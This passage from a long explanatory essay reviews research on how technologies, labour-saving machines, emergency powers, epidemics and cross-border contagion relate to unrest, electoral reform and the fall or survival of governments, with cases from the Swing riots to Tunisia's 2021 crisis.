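In a later study of trade in AI, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite surveillance cameras. Police used phone data to track down some protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions in December.

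### Few studies of fallen governments

Nearly all of this research measures protests, votes or trust rather than whether leaders or regimes fell. This is partly because a government falls in the whole country at once, so researchers cannot study its fall by comparing regions with and without a phone signal. They have to compare countries instead, which is harder because governments influence when their countries get a technology, and because an uprising in one country can encourage people in another.

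Rød and Weidmann compared countries and found that the internet had no effect on whether autocracies moved toward democracy during the internet's first two decades. It may still have affected how long autocrats stayed in power, since they often lose power to other autocrats.

Some studies of elections come closer to measuring a change of government. Guriev and colleagues cite Luke Miner's finding that high-speed internet helped end the Malaysian ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. The coalition lost its usual two-thirds majority in parliament in 2008, but it stayed in power until 2018.

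## Labour-saving machines, rapid growth and new weapons

Phones and social media helped people organize protests over existing grievances, but machines that take over people's work can create new ones. The evidence links these machines to riots, votes and electoral reform far more than to coups, which the main studies did not measure.

### Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830–1832

In the early nineteenth century, English farm laborers spent much of the winter beating grain from its husks by hand, work that brought in up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and soon spread across 45 counties. In more than 3,000 incidents, laborers and village craftsmen smashed machines, burned farm property and attacked local officials, often in the name of an imaginary "Captain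 Swing".

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines and added the machines listed in farm surveys. They then compared the locations of these machines with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared unrest, which would hide part of the machines' effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil.

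With this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Machines missing from the records could explain much of this gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the effect would be about 0.7 riots per real machine. The estimate from the simple comparison would also be too low, because many parishes with no recorded machine would have had one.

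Wheat districts might have rioted more for some other reason, but Caprettini and Voth found that soil was unrelated to poor relief, the share of people working in agriculture, or unrest before 1830. The last test is weak because they found only 0.07 incidents per parish in the seven decades before 1830, compared with 0.31 in the next three years.

Machines had about a third as much effect on riots in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers once kept animals. These comparisons do not use the soil instrument, so they are less reliable than the main result.

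The riots did not bring down the state. Soldiers suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government had also defeated the Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1813. According to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808.

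### How the riots helped electoral reform

A government led by the Whigs, who favored limited electoral reform, took office in November 1830. Its reform bill passed the House of Commons by one vote the next March, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked for an election that became a referendum on the bill.

In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Pro-reform candidates gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby. By the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of these candidates' gains since the 1830 election. A second estimate, which uses travel time from the village where the riots began as an instrument, is large enough to account for all of the gains. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

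At most 3% of the English population could vote, and the rioters could not, so the riots must have worked by alarming voters. The House of Lords still rejected the bill, and it became law only in June 1832, after further riots in industrial towns and after the king promised to create new lords if necessary.

The Great Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but farm laborers still had no vote. This only partly fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the elite gives the vote to the poor people who threaten it. Parliament gave the vote to property owners, perhaps to keep them from siding with the poor. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, which studies the Commons vote of March 1831, finds that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest mattered as well as riots.

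Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. Knutsen and Djuve, by contrast, found no systematic link between economic crises and liberalizing reforms. Both findings could be right if most economic crises do not produce a credible threat of revolution.

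### Robots and votes

Workers who lose their jobs to machines today can usually vote. Frey and his coauthors studied how industrial robots affected the 2016 US presidential election. They calculated each local labor market's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs by the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry from 2011 to 2015, and adding up the results. For example, if car plants employed 10% of local workers and the car industry added 20 robots per thousand workers nationally, that industry would add 2 to the area's exposure.

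Each unit of exposure raised Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote, relative to Mitt Romney's in 2012, by an estimated 1.3 percentage points. This estimate uses each area's mix of industries in 1980 as an instrument. Without it, the estimate is about 0.5 points.

Frey and colleagues then calculated that if exposure had grown by 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. The evidence that robots decided the election is much weaker than the evidence that they moved votes toward Trump, because Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points in this calculation. With a slightly smaller effect, Trump would have kept that state and won with 280 electoral votes to 258.

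*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. It estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots spread, because a measure based on current jobs would miss some of the people automation hurt most. For example, a worker who lost a factory job to a robot may now stock shelves. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, a large difference given that average support was about 5%.

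An earlier paper by the same economists, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that exposure to robots also made people less satisfied with democracy. Such changes could eventually endanger a democracy if voters elect a leader who removes checks on their own power, but these studies did not test whether that happened.

### Early evidence on AI

The first studies of AI and politics have produced conflicting results, partly because AI had displaced few workers when researchers collected most of their data. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) used job advertisements to measure demand for AI workers in US counties. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of vacancies involving AI, or about 0.1%, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

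They think AI improved local economies, leading moderate voters to reward the party in power, and that it also attracted educated workers, who lean left. The effect seems too large for such a small change in vacancies. It also comes from one election with a Democrat in the White House, so we can't tell whether a Republican president would have benefited in the same way.

Simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because exposure to AI is related to party. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and attributed this to the kinds of jobs people there do. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that Democrats work in more exposed occupations than Republicans.

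European studies disagree about how exposure to AI affects workers' politics. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that workers in exposed occupations in Western Europe were less likely than others to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that exposure was associated with more support for the radical right across 26 European countries. It measures exposure by comparing patents with the tasks in each occupation, and its survey data predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

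Workers in exposed occupations also do not necessarily expect to lose their jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that some groups of UK workers were more supportive of redistribution if they thought AI would replace them. Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026) describes research by a German and Austrian team on how such fears could erode trust in democracy. Opinions could therefore change quickly if workers who now expect to gain from AI began to lose their jobs.

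### Whether fast growth is dangerous in itself

Olson's claim that rapid growth destabilizes countries has had fewer direct tests than the claim that slumps do. As Caprettini and Voth point out, research on income and unrest has concentrated on bad shocks. Many panel studies also assume that each percentage point of growth has the same effect in good years and bad. Suppose the yearly risk of a coup is 6% in slumps, 2% in ordinary years and 4% in booms. A straight line fitted to these rates would suggest that growth makes countries safer, even though the risk is twice as high in booms as in ordinary years.

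Przeworski and Limongi avoided this problem by looking at fast-growing countries separately, and they found no added danger in booms. But only 20 democracies in their panel broke down after a year of growth, fast or slow, so they could easily have missed a moderate extra risk from booms.

Local booms can change who wins elections. Antoniades and colleagues cite a study that found the US fracking boom doubled the chance that a Republican would unseat a Democrat. Replacing one elected politician with another does not threaten democracy.

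Very few cases combine rapid growth with falling demand for labor, the combination that would matter most if AI replaced many workers. In Britain between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%, according to figures collected by Frey and his coauthors. Working hours rose by about 20% over roughly the same period, so hourly pay probably fell. Economic historians still argue about the wage figures. Output per worker grew by about 0.6% a year, which is slow by modern standards.

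China is a closer match in speed. State firms laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s while the economy grew by about 8% a year. Many of those workers protested, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Private firms and coastal factories were hiring at the time, however, so China's experience does not show what would happen if demand for labor fell throughout a fast-growing economy.

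### Railways and mass armies

Technology can also change how much rulers need their people as soldiers. Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies by wagon or take food from the land it crossed, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Trains could supply far larger forces, and the telegraph let generals command them.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured the armies of 13 great powers in years of war between 1600 and 2000. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, armies were on average about 2 million larger than before. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, more than double its eighteenth-century level. They found no similar jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army.

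The two world wars account for much of the increase, and other industrial advances came at the same time as railways. But Onorato and colleagues also found that countries with more track mobilized more of their people. Planning for war probably doesn't explain this, because earlier research found that governments planning for war tended to take control of their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track.

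A ruler who needs millions of soldiers has a reason to treat them better. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces the summary of a paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that elites provided public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept conscription. Elites also promoted a shared national identity, which may have been a cheaper way to win soldiers' loyalty.

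Conscripts did not necessarily get a say in government. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, Austria in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874, and none of them was a democracy. Britain and the United States, which had much stronger elected governments, waited until 1916 and 1917. But a mass army can turn against its ruler, as the conscripts of the Petrograd garrison did in 1917.

After about 1970, the share of their population that great powers mobilized for war fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and his coauthors attribute this partly to missiles and other weapons that can hit distant targets precisely, though they had few recent wars to study. Many more countries became democracies over the next quarter century even as armies shrank, which suggests that rulers did not share power only because they needed soldiers. Governments in these countries still depended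 on citizens as workers and taxpayers, though AI might reduce that dependence.

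## Emergency powers and epidemics

Governments that face riots or other crises can declare a state of emergency, which temporarily lifts some of the legal limits on their power. This may help a democracy survive the crisis, but it also gives an elected leader a legal way to weaken democracy. Leaders choose when to declare an emergency, so it is hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline or whether leaders who already want more power declare them more often. Epidemics make these explanations easier to separate, because a virus can give nearly every government the same reason to act at the same time.

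### What an emergency allows

France adopted the first modern constitutional rules for emergencies in 1795, and about 90% of constitutions now have such rules. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) compares 351 constitutions, some no longer in force. Most let the executive restrict movement, ban demonstrations and strikes, and censor the press. Many also let the police search homes without a warrant or let the government use soldiers within the country. Armenia's 1995 constitution ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency.

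It also matters who can declare an emergency and who can end it. In the Roman Republic, emergency powers expired after six months. The table shows how common some modern rules are among the constitutions for which data are available.

| Rule | Earlier share | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Another body has to approve it | 44% (1950) | 56% |
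| It has a time limit, and the legislature decides on extensions | 19% (1979) | 36% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature while it lasts | 4% (1979) | 15% |
| The government may suspend some rights | 70% (1950) | 69% |

Checks on emergency powers have become more common, but most constitutions still have no time limit of this kind. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority in parliament for each extension, so that an ever smaller minority could end the emergency.

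Constitutions also list the events that justify declaring an emergency. Nearly half name war and more than a third name natural disasters, but only 8% name an economic emergency. A government facing mass unemployment caused by AI, for example, would usually have to rely on a vaguer ground such as internal security.

Bjørnskov and Voigt score each constitution from 0 to 1 according to how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. Ghana's constitution scored 0.14 at independence in 1957 and 0.51 after a rewrite in 1969. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Scores average 0.31 in both democracies and autocracies, so the text alone is a poor guide to how a government will behave.

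The scores also leave out emergency powers that come from ordinary laws. American presidents declare national emergencies under such laws, and Donald Trump declared one over the trade deficit to impose tariffs. The US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs but did not settle whether the emergency itself was valid, according to *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on these powers.

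### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The second version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%, as did the version published in a journal in 2021. Both the 2019 and 2020 versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase probably came from changes in the coding or the statistical model, and the estimate is evidently sensitive to such choices.

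The two figures differ little in absolute terms. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, its chance in an emergency year would be 3.2% by the first estimate and 3.5% by the second. By either estimate, more than 96% of emergency years would pass without a decline starting.

Lührmann and Rooney reported in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) that 86% of the democratic declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. But most declines end that way with or without an emergency. Of 96 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 77 (80%) led to a breakdown.

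Lührmann and Rooney took account of economic development and inequality, but nobody can directly measure whether a leader wants to dismantle democracy. Leaders who do may be more likely to declare emergencies, which could explain the whole result. In a hypothetical group of 100 democracies, 20 have leaders who want to remove the checks on their power. Those 20 have a 10% chance of decline each year, with or without an emergency, and the other 80 have a 1% chance. If five of the 20 and eight of the 80 are under an emergency, the average risk is about 4.5% in the countries with emergencies and 2.6% in the rest. The risk is 75% higher under an emergency, even though emergencies have no effect in any of these countries.

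A third factor, such as an economic crisis, could also cause both the emergency and the democratic decline. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. Such crises endanger weak democracies even without a declared emergency.

Comparing emergencies by their cause can help separate these explanations. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic political events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. This suggests that leaders' motives matter, because a leader can provoke or exaggerate unrest but cannot cause an earthquake. Disaster emergencies may also be less dangerous because they are often short and cover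 only part of a country. Peltz found less abuse where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

The powers themselves also seem to matter. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that many countries quickly returned to their earlier level of civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power. In most countries, earlier politicians wrote those rules, so the rules do not simply reflect the current leader's ambitions. Hungary is an exception, because Viktor Orbán's party wrote the 2011 constitution.

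### Weimar Germany, India, Turkey and France

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let Germany's president issue decrees, suspend basic rights and use the army to restore order. The Reichstag (parliament) could cancel a decree, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 100 times between 1919 and 1925, partly against armed revolts, and democracy survived.

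In July 1930 the Reichstag canceled budget decrees issued by President Paul von Hindenburg. He dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decrees again, and the Nazis became the second-largest party in the election that followed. Chancellors without a majority came to depend on Hindenburg's decrees. In 1932 he signed about 60 of them, while the Reichstag passed only five laws. After a fire in the Reichstag building in February 1933, Hitler's government used Article 48, the constitution's emergency powers clause, to suspend freedom of speech and assembly and to jail opponents without trial. That decree stayed in force until 1945.

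Emergency rule in 1930 was partly a result of Germany's political crisis, because the parties could not form a majority. It also made the crisis worse by letting the parties avoid compromise and getting Germans used to government without parliament. When Hitler became chancellor, he could start arresting his opponents without a new law.

India's emergency of 1975 has a clearer motive. The country had already been under an emergency since its war with Pakistan in December 1971, and it had remained a democracy. On June 12, 1975, a court ruled that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law and canceled her election to parliament. Less than two weeks later, she had the president declare a second emergency over "internal disturbance". She already had many of the powers she needed, but the ruling had put her position at risk. The police jailed opposition leaders, the government censored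 newspapers, and parliament postponed the next election and amended the constitution to limit court review of emergencies.

Indira Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost. The new government undid much of what she had done and made emergencies harder to declare. A study that followed India for only one year after the emergency began in June 1975 would record a collapse of democracy and miss the recovery.

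Turkey declared a state of emergency in July 2016 after a coup attempt. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had already been tightening its control over the courts and the media for years. Under the emergency, the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority. In 2017 voters narrowly approved a presidential system after a campaign in which the opposition could not compete freely. The emergency ended in July 2018, but by then the new constitution let Erdoğan govern by decree without a state of emergency.

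President François Hollande declared a state of emergency in France after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. The police searched thousands of homes without a judge's warrant. But the 2017 elections went ahead, the governing party lost badly, and the new president, Emmanuel Macron, let the emergency end that November. Before it ended, parliament wrote milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

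Both emergencies lasted about two years and followed a violent attack, so neither their length nor a real threat explains why they ended differently. France's courts and opposition were much stronger beforehand, which fits Peltz's findings.

### Recent work on how leaders use emergencies

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares Turkey and India with Hungary, Venezuela and South Korea. Emergencies played a significant part in weakening democracy in these countries. But democracy had already declined in all five, so the comparison cannot show how often emergencies end harmlessly.

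A leader may not need a formal emergency to make laws by decree. In 2000 Venezuela's National Assembly gave Hugo Chávez temporary power to make laws, and he issued 49 decrees. A study that counted only declared emergencies would miss this case.

South Korea's emergency lasted only a few hours. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, staff helped keep the soldiers out of the chamber, and some of the troops hesitated. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, as the constitution allowed, but they could do so only because enough of them got into the building. Yoon later lost office.

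Limiting emergency powers might also lead a determined leader to use other methods. Van Lit and van Ham (2025), in *The would-be autocrats' toolkit*, identified 53 episodes since 1990 in which elected incumbents weakened democracy. From case studies of 44 of these episodes, they collected more than 400 different actions, including packing courts and setting up rival institutions. They argue that a crisis can serve as a pretext for such actions but does not by itself cause them.

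Some governments declare emergencies so often that these declarations are no longer exceptional. In November 2025 Peru declared a 60-day emergency in several provinces because of crime and sent soldiers to support the police. Lawfare describes this as part of a wider trend in Latin America. The effects of such emergencies are harder to measure because there may be no normal period to compare them with.

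### Covid-19 as a test

By May 10, 2020, about half of the world's governments, 99 in all, had declared an emergency over Covid-19 (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2021, *This time is different?*). At least 125 did so over the whole pandemic. Others took similar measures without declaring an emergency. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees.

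This weakens the objection that only failing democracies declare emergencies, but it does not remove it, because governments still chose which powers to use. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if their constitutions gave them more power during one. Among democracies where the executive had little power to issue decrees in normal times, 79% declared an emergency. Where the executive had more of this power, and so less need for an emergency, the figure was 41% to 60%, depending on how much the government stood to gain from declaring one.

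Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency when they had recorded more infections. These results do not support their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant to these decisions. Both the disease and the prospect of more power seem to have played a part.

They also found no clear evidence that governments took more action against journalists after declaring an emergency. In autocracies, however, the constitution seemed to matter. Where it gave the government few emergency powers, 16% of autocracies arrested journalists, compared with 52% where it gave many.

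A democracy could also break its own rules without becoming an autocracy. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. This may be because strict laws are easier to break. A democratic government might break the law by imposing a short lockdown without a vote in parliament, while an autocrat might jail critics legally. But the paper also found more unlawful behavior where the constitution's emergency rules were more permissive, which strict laws cannot explain.

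Even with nearly every country under emergency measures, a real effect on democracy would have been hard to detect. If 90 democracies each had a 3% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, two or three would do so. If emergencies raised that risk by 75% everywhere, about two more would start to decline. The pandemic also hit all countries at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

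### What V-Dem forecast and what followed

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, April 2020) put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and 34 at medium risk. It rated each government's response on nine criteria, such as limits on the media, the courts or parliament, and used the worst rating, so one severe violation was enough to put a country at high risk. It also raised a country's risk by one level if its democracy had already been declining.

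The forecast did not include a probability of decline for each group, so its accuracy is hard to judge. The last rule also means that a later decline in a high-risk country might only be the continuation of an earlier one.

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), a V-Dem study, tracked 144 countries. The number with major violations of democratic standards fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the number with none rose from 17 to 34. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues concluded that the worst fears had not come true. Violations were still common. Of the 144 countries, 98 placed major limits on the media at some point, 39 placed moderate or major limits on the legislature, and only 13 committed no violations at any point.

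Hellmeier, Cole and colleagues (2021) found in *State of the world 2020* that the pandemic had only limited direct effects on liberal democracy in 2020. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

Courts stopped some abuses. In Lesotho, Prime Minister Thomas Thabane declared an emergency in March 2020 and closed parliament. The High Court ruled the closure illegal in April, parliament met again, and Thabane resigned in May after his coalition collapsed. In El Salvador, the Supreme Court ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele's detention of people under the Covid rules, but he ignored the rulings. His party won control of the legislature in 2021 and removed the judges who had opposed him. Their replacements allowed him to run for a second consecutive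 term, which the constitution had appeared to forbid, and he won it in 2024. A measure that counted only Covid violations would show improvement as the lockdown ended, even though the lasting damage came later.

Hungary worried people most. On March 30, 2020, parliament let Orbán rule by decree with no end date and made spreading false information about the epidemic a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. His government gave up its decree powers in June, but a new law made it easier to declare a health emergency, and the government declared another general emergency that November. In 2022 it amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighboring country, and used the war in Ukraine to continue ruling by decree. It had first used migration to justify emergency powers in 2015.

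V-Dem had already stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy before parliament passed the emergency law, so Covid-19 did not end Hungarian democracy. Orbán had held a two-thirds majority for most of the previous decade and could pass nearly any law he wanted. The emergency let him act faster and with less debate, so the pandemic probably strengthened the control he already had.

*COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites other scholars who make the same argument about El Salvador, Georgia, India and Indonesia. Studies of the Czech Republic and Slovakia found that the pandemic did not deepen existing problems with democracy. One study in the review found that countries with a stronger rule of law and more democratic elections faced less risk of backsliding. These findings fit the view that emergency powers are most dangerous where a leader is already weakening democracy, but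 those leaders might have gone just as far without the pandemic.

### Unrest after epidemics

Emergency measures make it harder to protest while an epidemic lasts, but anger may build up in the meantime. In *Social Repercussions of Pandemics* (2021), Philip Barrett and Sophia Chen of the International Monetary Fund used a monthly index of unrest in 130 countries based on press reports. Countries with more epidemics had more unrest on average. Unrest did not rise right after an outbreak, but the risk of riots and antigovernment demonstrations grew later. The risk of a government crisis, meaning a situation that threatens to bring down the government, was also higher in the two years after a severe epidemic.

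Two of their colleagues, Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Rui Xu, reached a similar conclusion in *A Vicious Cycle* (2020). They examined 133 countries after five outbreaks: SARS in 2003, H1N1 flu in 2009, MERS in 2012, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. Unrest began to rise about 14 months after an outbreak and peaked after about two years. They argue that epidemics cause unrest by reducing growth and increasing inequality, and that unrest then harms the economy further.

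The size of this effect is hard to interpret, because Sedik and Xu measured unrest with a risk-rating firm's scores for civil disorder, which do not correspond to a number of riots. The timing is also open to doubt, because H1N1, which reached far more countries than the other four diseases, arrived during a world recession and two years before the Arab uprisings. Removing shocks common to all countries would not fully solve this problem, because the uprisings were concentrated in one region.

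Unrest during Covid-19 seemed to follow the predicted pattern at first, falling sharply worldwide in the spring of 2020. The predicted rise, 14 months after the start of the pandemic, would have come in about May 2021, with a peak in early 2022. Colombia had huge protests in the spring of 2021 over a tax increase meant to help pay for pandemic spending, and several other countries had serious unrest over the next year. But food and fuel prices also rose steeply in that period, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the pandemic was not the only likely cause.

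An epidemic's political effects might appear much later. Kristian Blickle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that German cities with more deaths in the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 gave more votes to the extreme right in 1932 and 1933. But Germany had since gone through hyperinflation and the Depression, and cities with more flu deaths may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the disease itself changed votes.

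### Unrest, repression and changes of government

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ada Gonzalez-Torres and Elena Esposito found that it increased civil violence in the region. In one Guinean village, residents who distrusted outsiders killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about the disease.

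A government can also gain support by fighting an epidemic. Matthias Flückiger, Markus Ludwig and Ali Sina Önder found that trust in government rose more in places with greater exposure to Ebola, especially where the authorities had responded strongly. Unrest can grow without most people turning against the government, as with early mobile phones.

None of the presidents of Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone lost power to a coup or revolt during the West African Ebola epidemic. In Liberia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf declared an emergency in August 2014 and sealed off a poor district of the capital. Soldiers fired on residents who tried to leave and killed a teenage boy. When Sirleaf later asked for wider powers, the House of Representatives refused. She let the emergency end that November and left office in 2018 after two terms. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, fell to a coup in September 2021,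 after he had changed the constitution and won a third term.

Governments also used force during Covid-19 without facing a revolt. Police in Kenya killed at least 12 people while enforcing curfews in the first weeks, according to Lührmann and colleagues, and President Uhuru Kenyatta served out his term. In Colombia, police killed dozens of protesters in 2021. President Iván Duque withdrew a tax increase and his finance minister resigned, but Duque stayed until his term ended in 2022, when voters elected Gustavo Petro, a former guerrilla. The unrest in Colombia would count as a major crisis in an index of unrest but would not appear in a list of irregular removals.

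Tunisia's democracy ended after unrest during the Covid-19 pandemic. In July 2021 the country had one of the worst outbreaks in Africa, and on July 25 crowds protested against the government's handling of the disease and the economy. That evening President Kais Saied invoked the emergency article of the constitution, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, although the article required parliament to remain in session during an emergency. The article also let the Constitutional Court decide after 30 days whether the emergency should continue, but Tunisia had no such court because politicians had spent years failing to agree on its judges. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* lists Tunisia, Afghanistan and Myanmar as the largest democratic declines of 2021 and describes all three as unrelated to Covid-19, which is doubtful for Tunisia given the outbreak and the protests.

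## Revolutions and coups that spread across borders

Eleven days after Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011, protesters filled Tahrir Square in Cairo. By mid-March there were also uprisings in Yemen, Bahrain, Libya and Syria. One revolt seems to have set off the next, but countries in the same region often share lenders, export prices and foreign patrons, so their governments might fall at around the same time even if no revolt inspired another. *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (Gunitsky, 2014) borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas at once, usually because it is raining and not because they are copying each other.

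### Contagion or a shared shock

Autocracies with democratic neighbors are more likely to become democracies, but this is weak evidence of contagion. Mexico, which became a democracy in 2000, would count as support even though the neighboring United States had been a democracy for generations. A better test is whether autocracies are more likely to democratize soon after a neighbor does. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, ran both tests on 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004. Having democratic neighbors clearly predicted democratization, but having neighbors that had democratized in the past year or two predicted it only weakly, and over three years the link disappeared. Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, had made a stronger case for outside influence.

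Neighboring countries also tend to have economic crises at the same time. Houle and colleagues counted an autocracy as in a growth crisis if its income per head had shrunk by more than 2% a year over three years. They found that 8% of autocracies were in crisis when none of their neighbors were, 41% when some were, and 68% when all were. Researchers who ignore this could easily conclude that a revolution or coup was imitating one next door when a regional slump had caused both.

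Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, tested whether countries imitate their neighbors. They scored countries' freedom from 2 to 14 in each year from 1972 to 1996 and measured the gap between each country and the average of its neighbors. A country at 5 whose neighbors score 11, 8 and 5 has a gap of 3. Imitation should raise its score, and raise it more if the gap is larger. They tried to rule out other explanations by accounting for income, worldwide trends and membership of the American or Soviet bloc. Each point of gap moved a country almost a quarter of a point toward its neighbors in a year, so the country in the example would gain about 0.7 points.

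That estimate comes only from years in which a country's score changed, about a quarter of the total, and the effect across all years was much smaller. The estimate also fell to 0.07 points with controls for regions instead of individual countries. Upheaval in a neighboring country made a country less likely to change at all the following year. Brinks and Coppedge suggest that rulers may take such upheaval as a warning and clamp down.

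Houle and colleagues think democratization in neighboring countries matters mainly after an autocracy has fallen. In their data, autocracies broke down at a rate of 7.8% a year, and about a quarter of those breakdowns led to democracy. Slow growth made a breakdown more likely, but democratization next door had no detectable effect on it. Once a regime had fallen, however, the chance of democracy was about 50% if half of the country's neighbors had become democracies in the past year. If the breakdown rate stayed the same, this would raise an autocracy's yearly chance of becoming a democracy from about 2% to 4%.

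This test could miss contagion like that of 2011. Mubarak fell four weeks after Ben Ali, when Tunisia was not yet a democracy, so a variable that counts new neighboring democracies would not have captured Tunisia's influence on Egypt. The published version, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), adds international political shocks to the economic ones.

### When a great power rises or falls

The most important political shock of this kind was Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop using force to keep Eastern Europe communist. Soviet troops had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once Soviet intervention was no longer a threat, several governments became vulnerable at the same time. Gunitsky calls this vertical diffusion, and distinguishes it from horizontal diffusion, in which a revolt spreads between countries without any change among the great powers.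 The two worked together in 1989, when Gorbachev's decision made revolution possible and successes in one country encouraged protesters in the next. China also had huge protests that spring, but its rulers did not depend on Soviet troops, and their own army crushed the movement in June.

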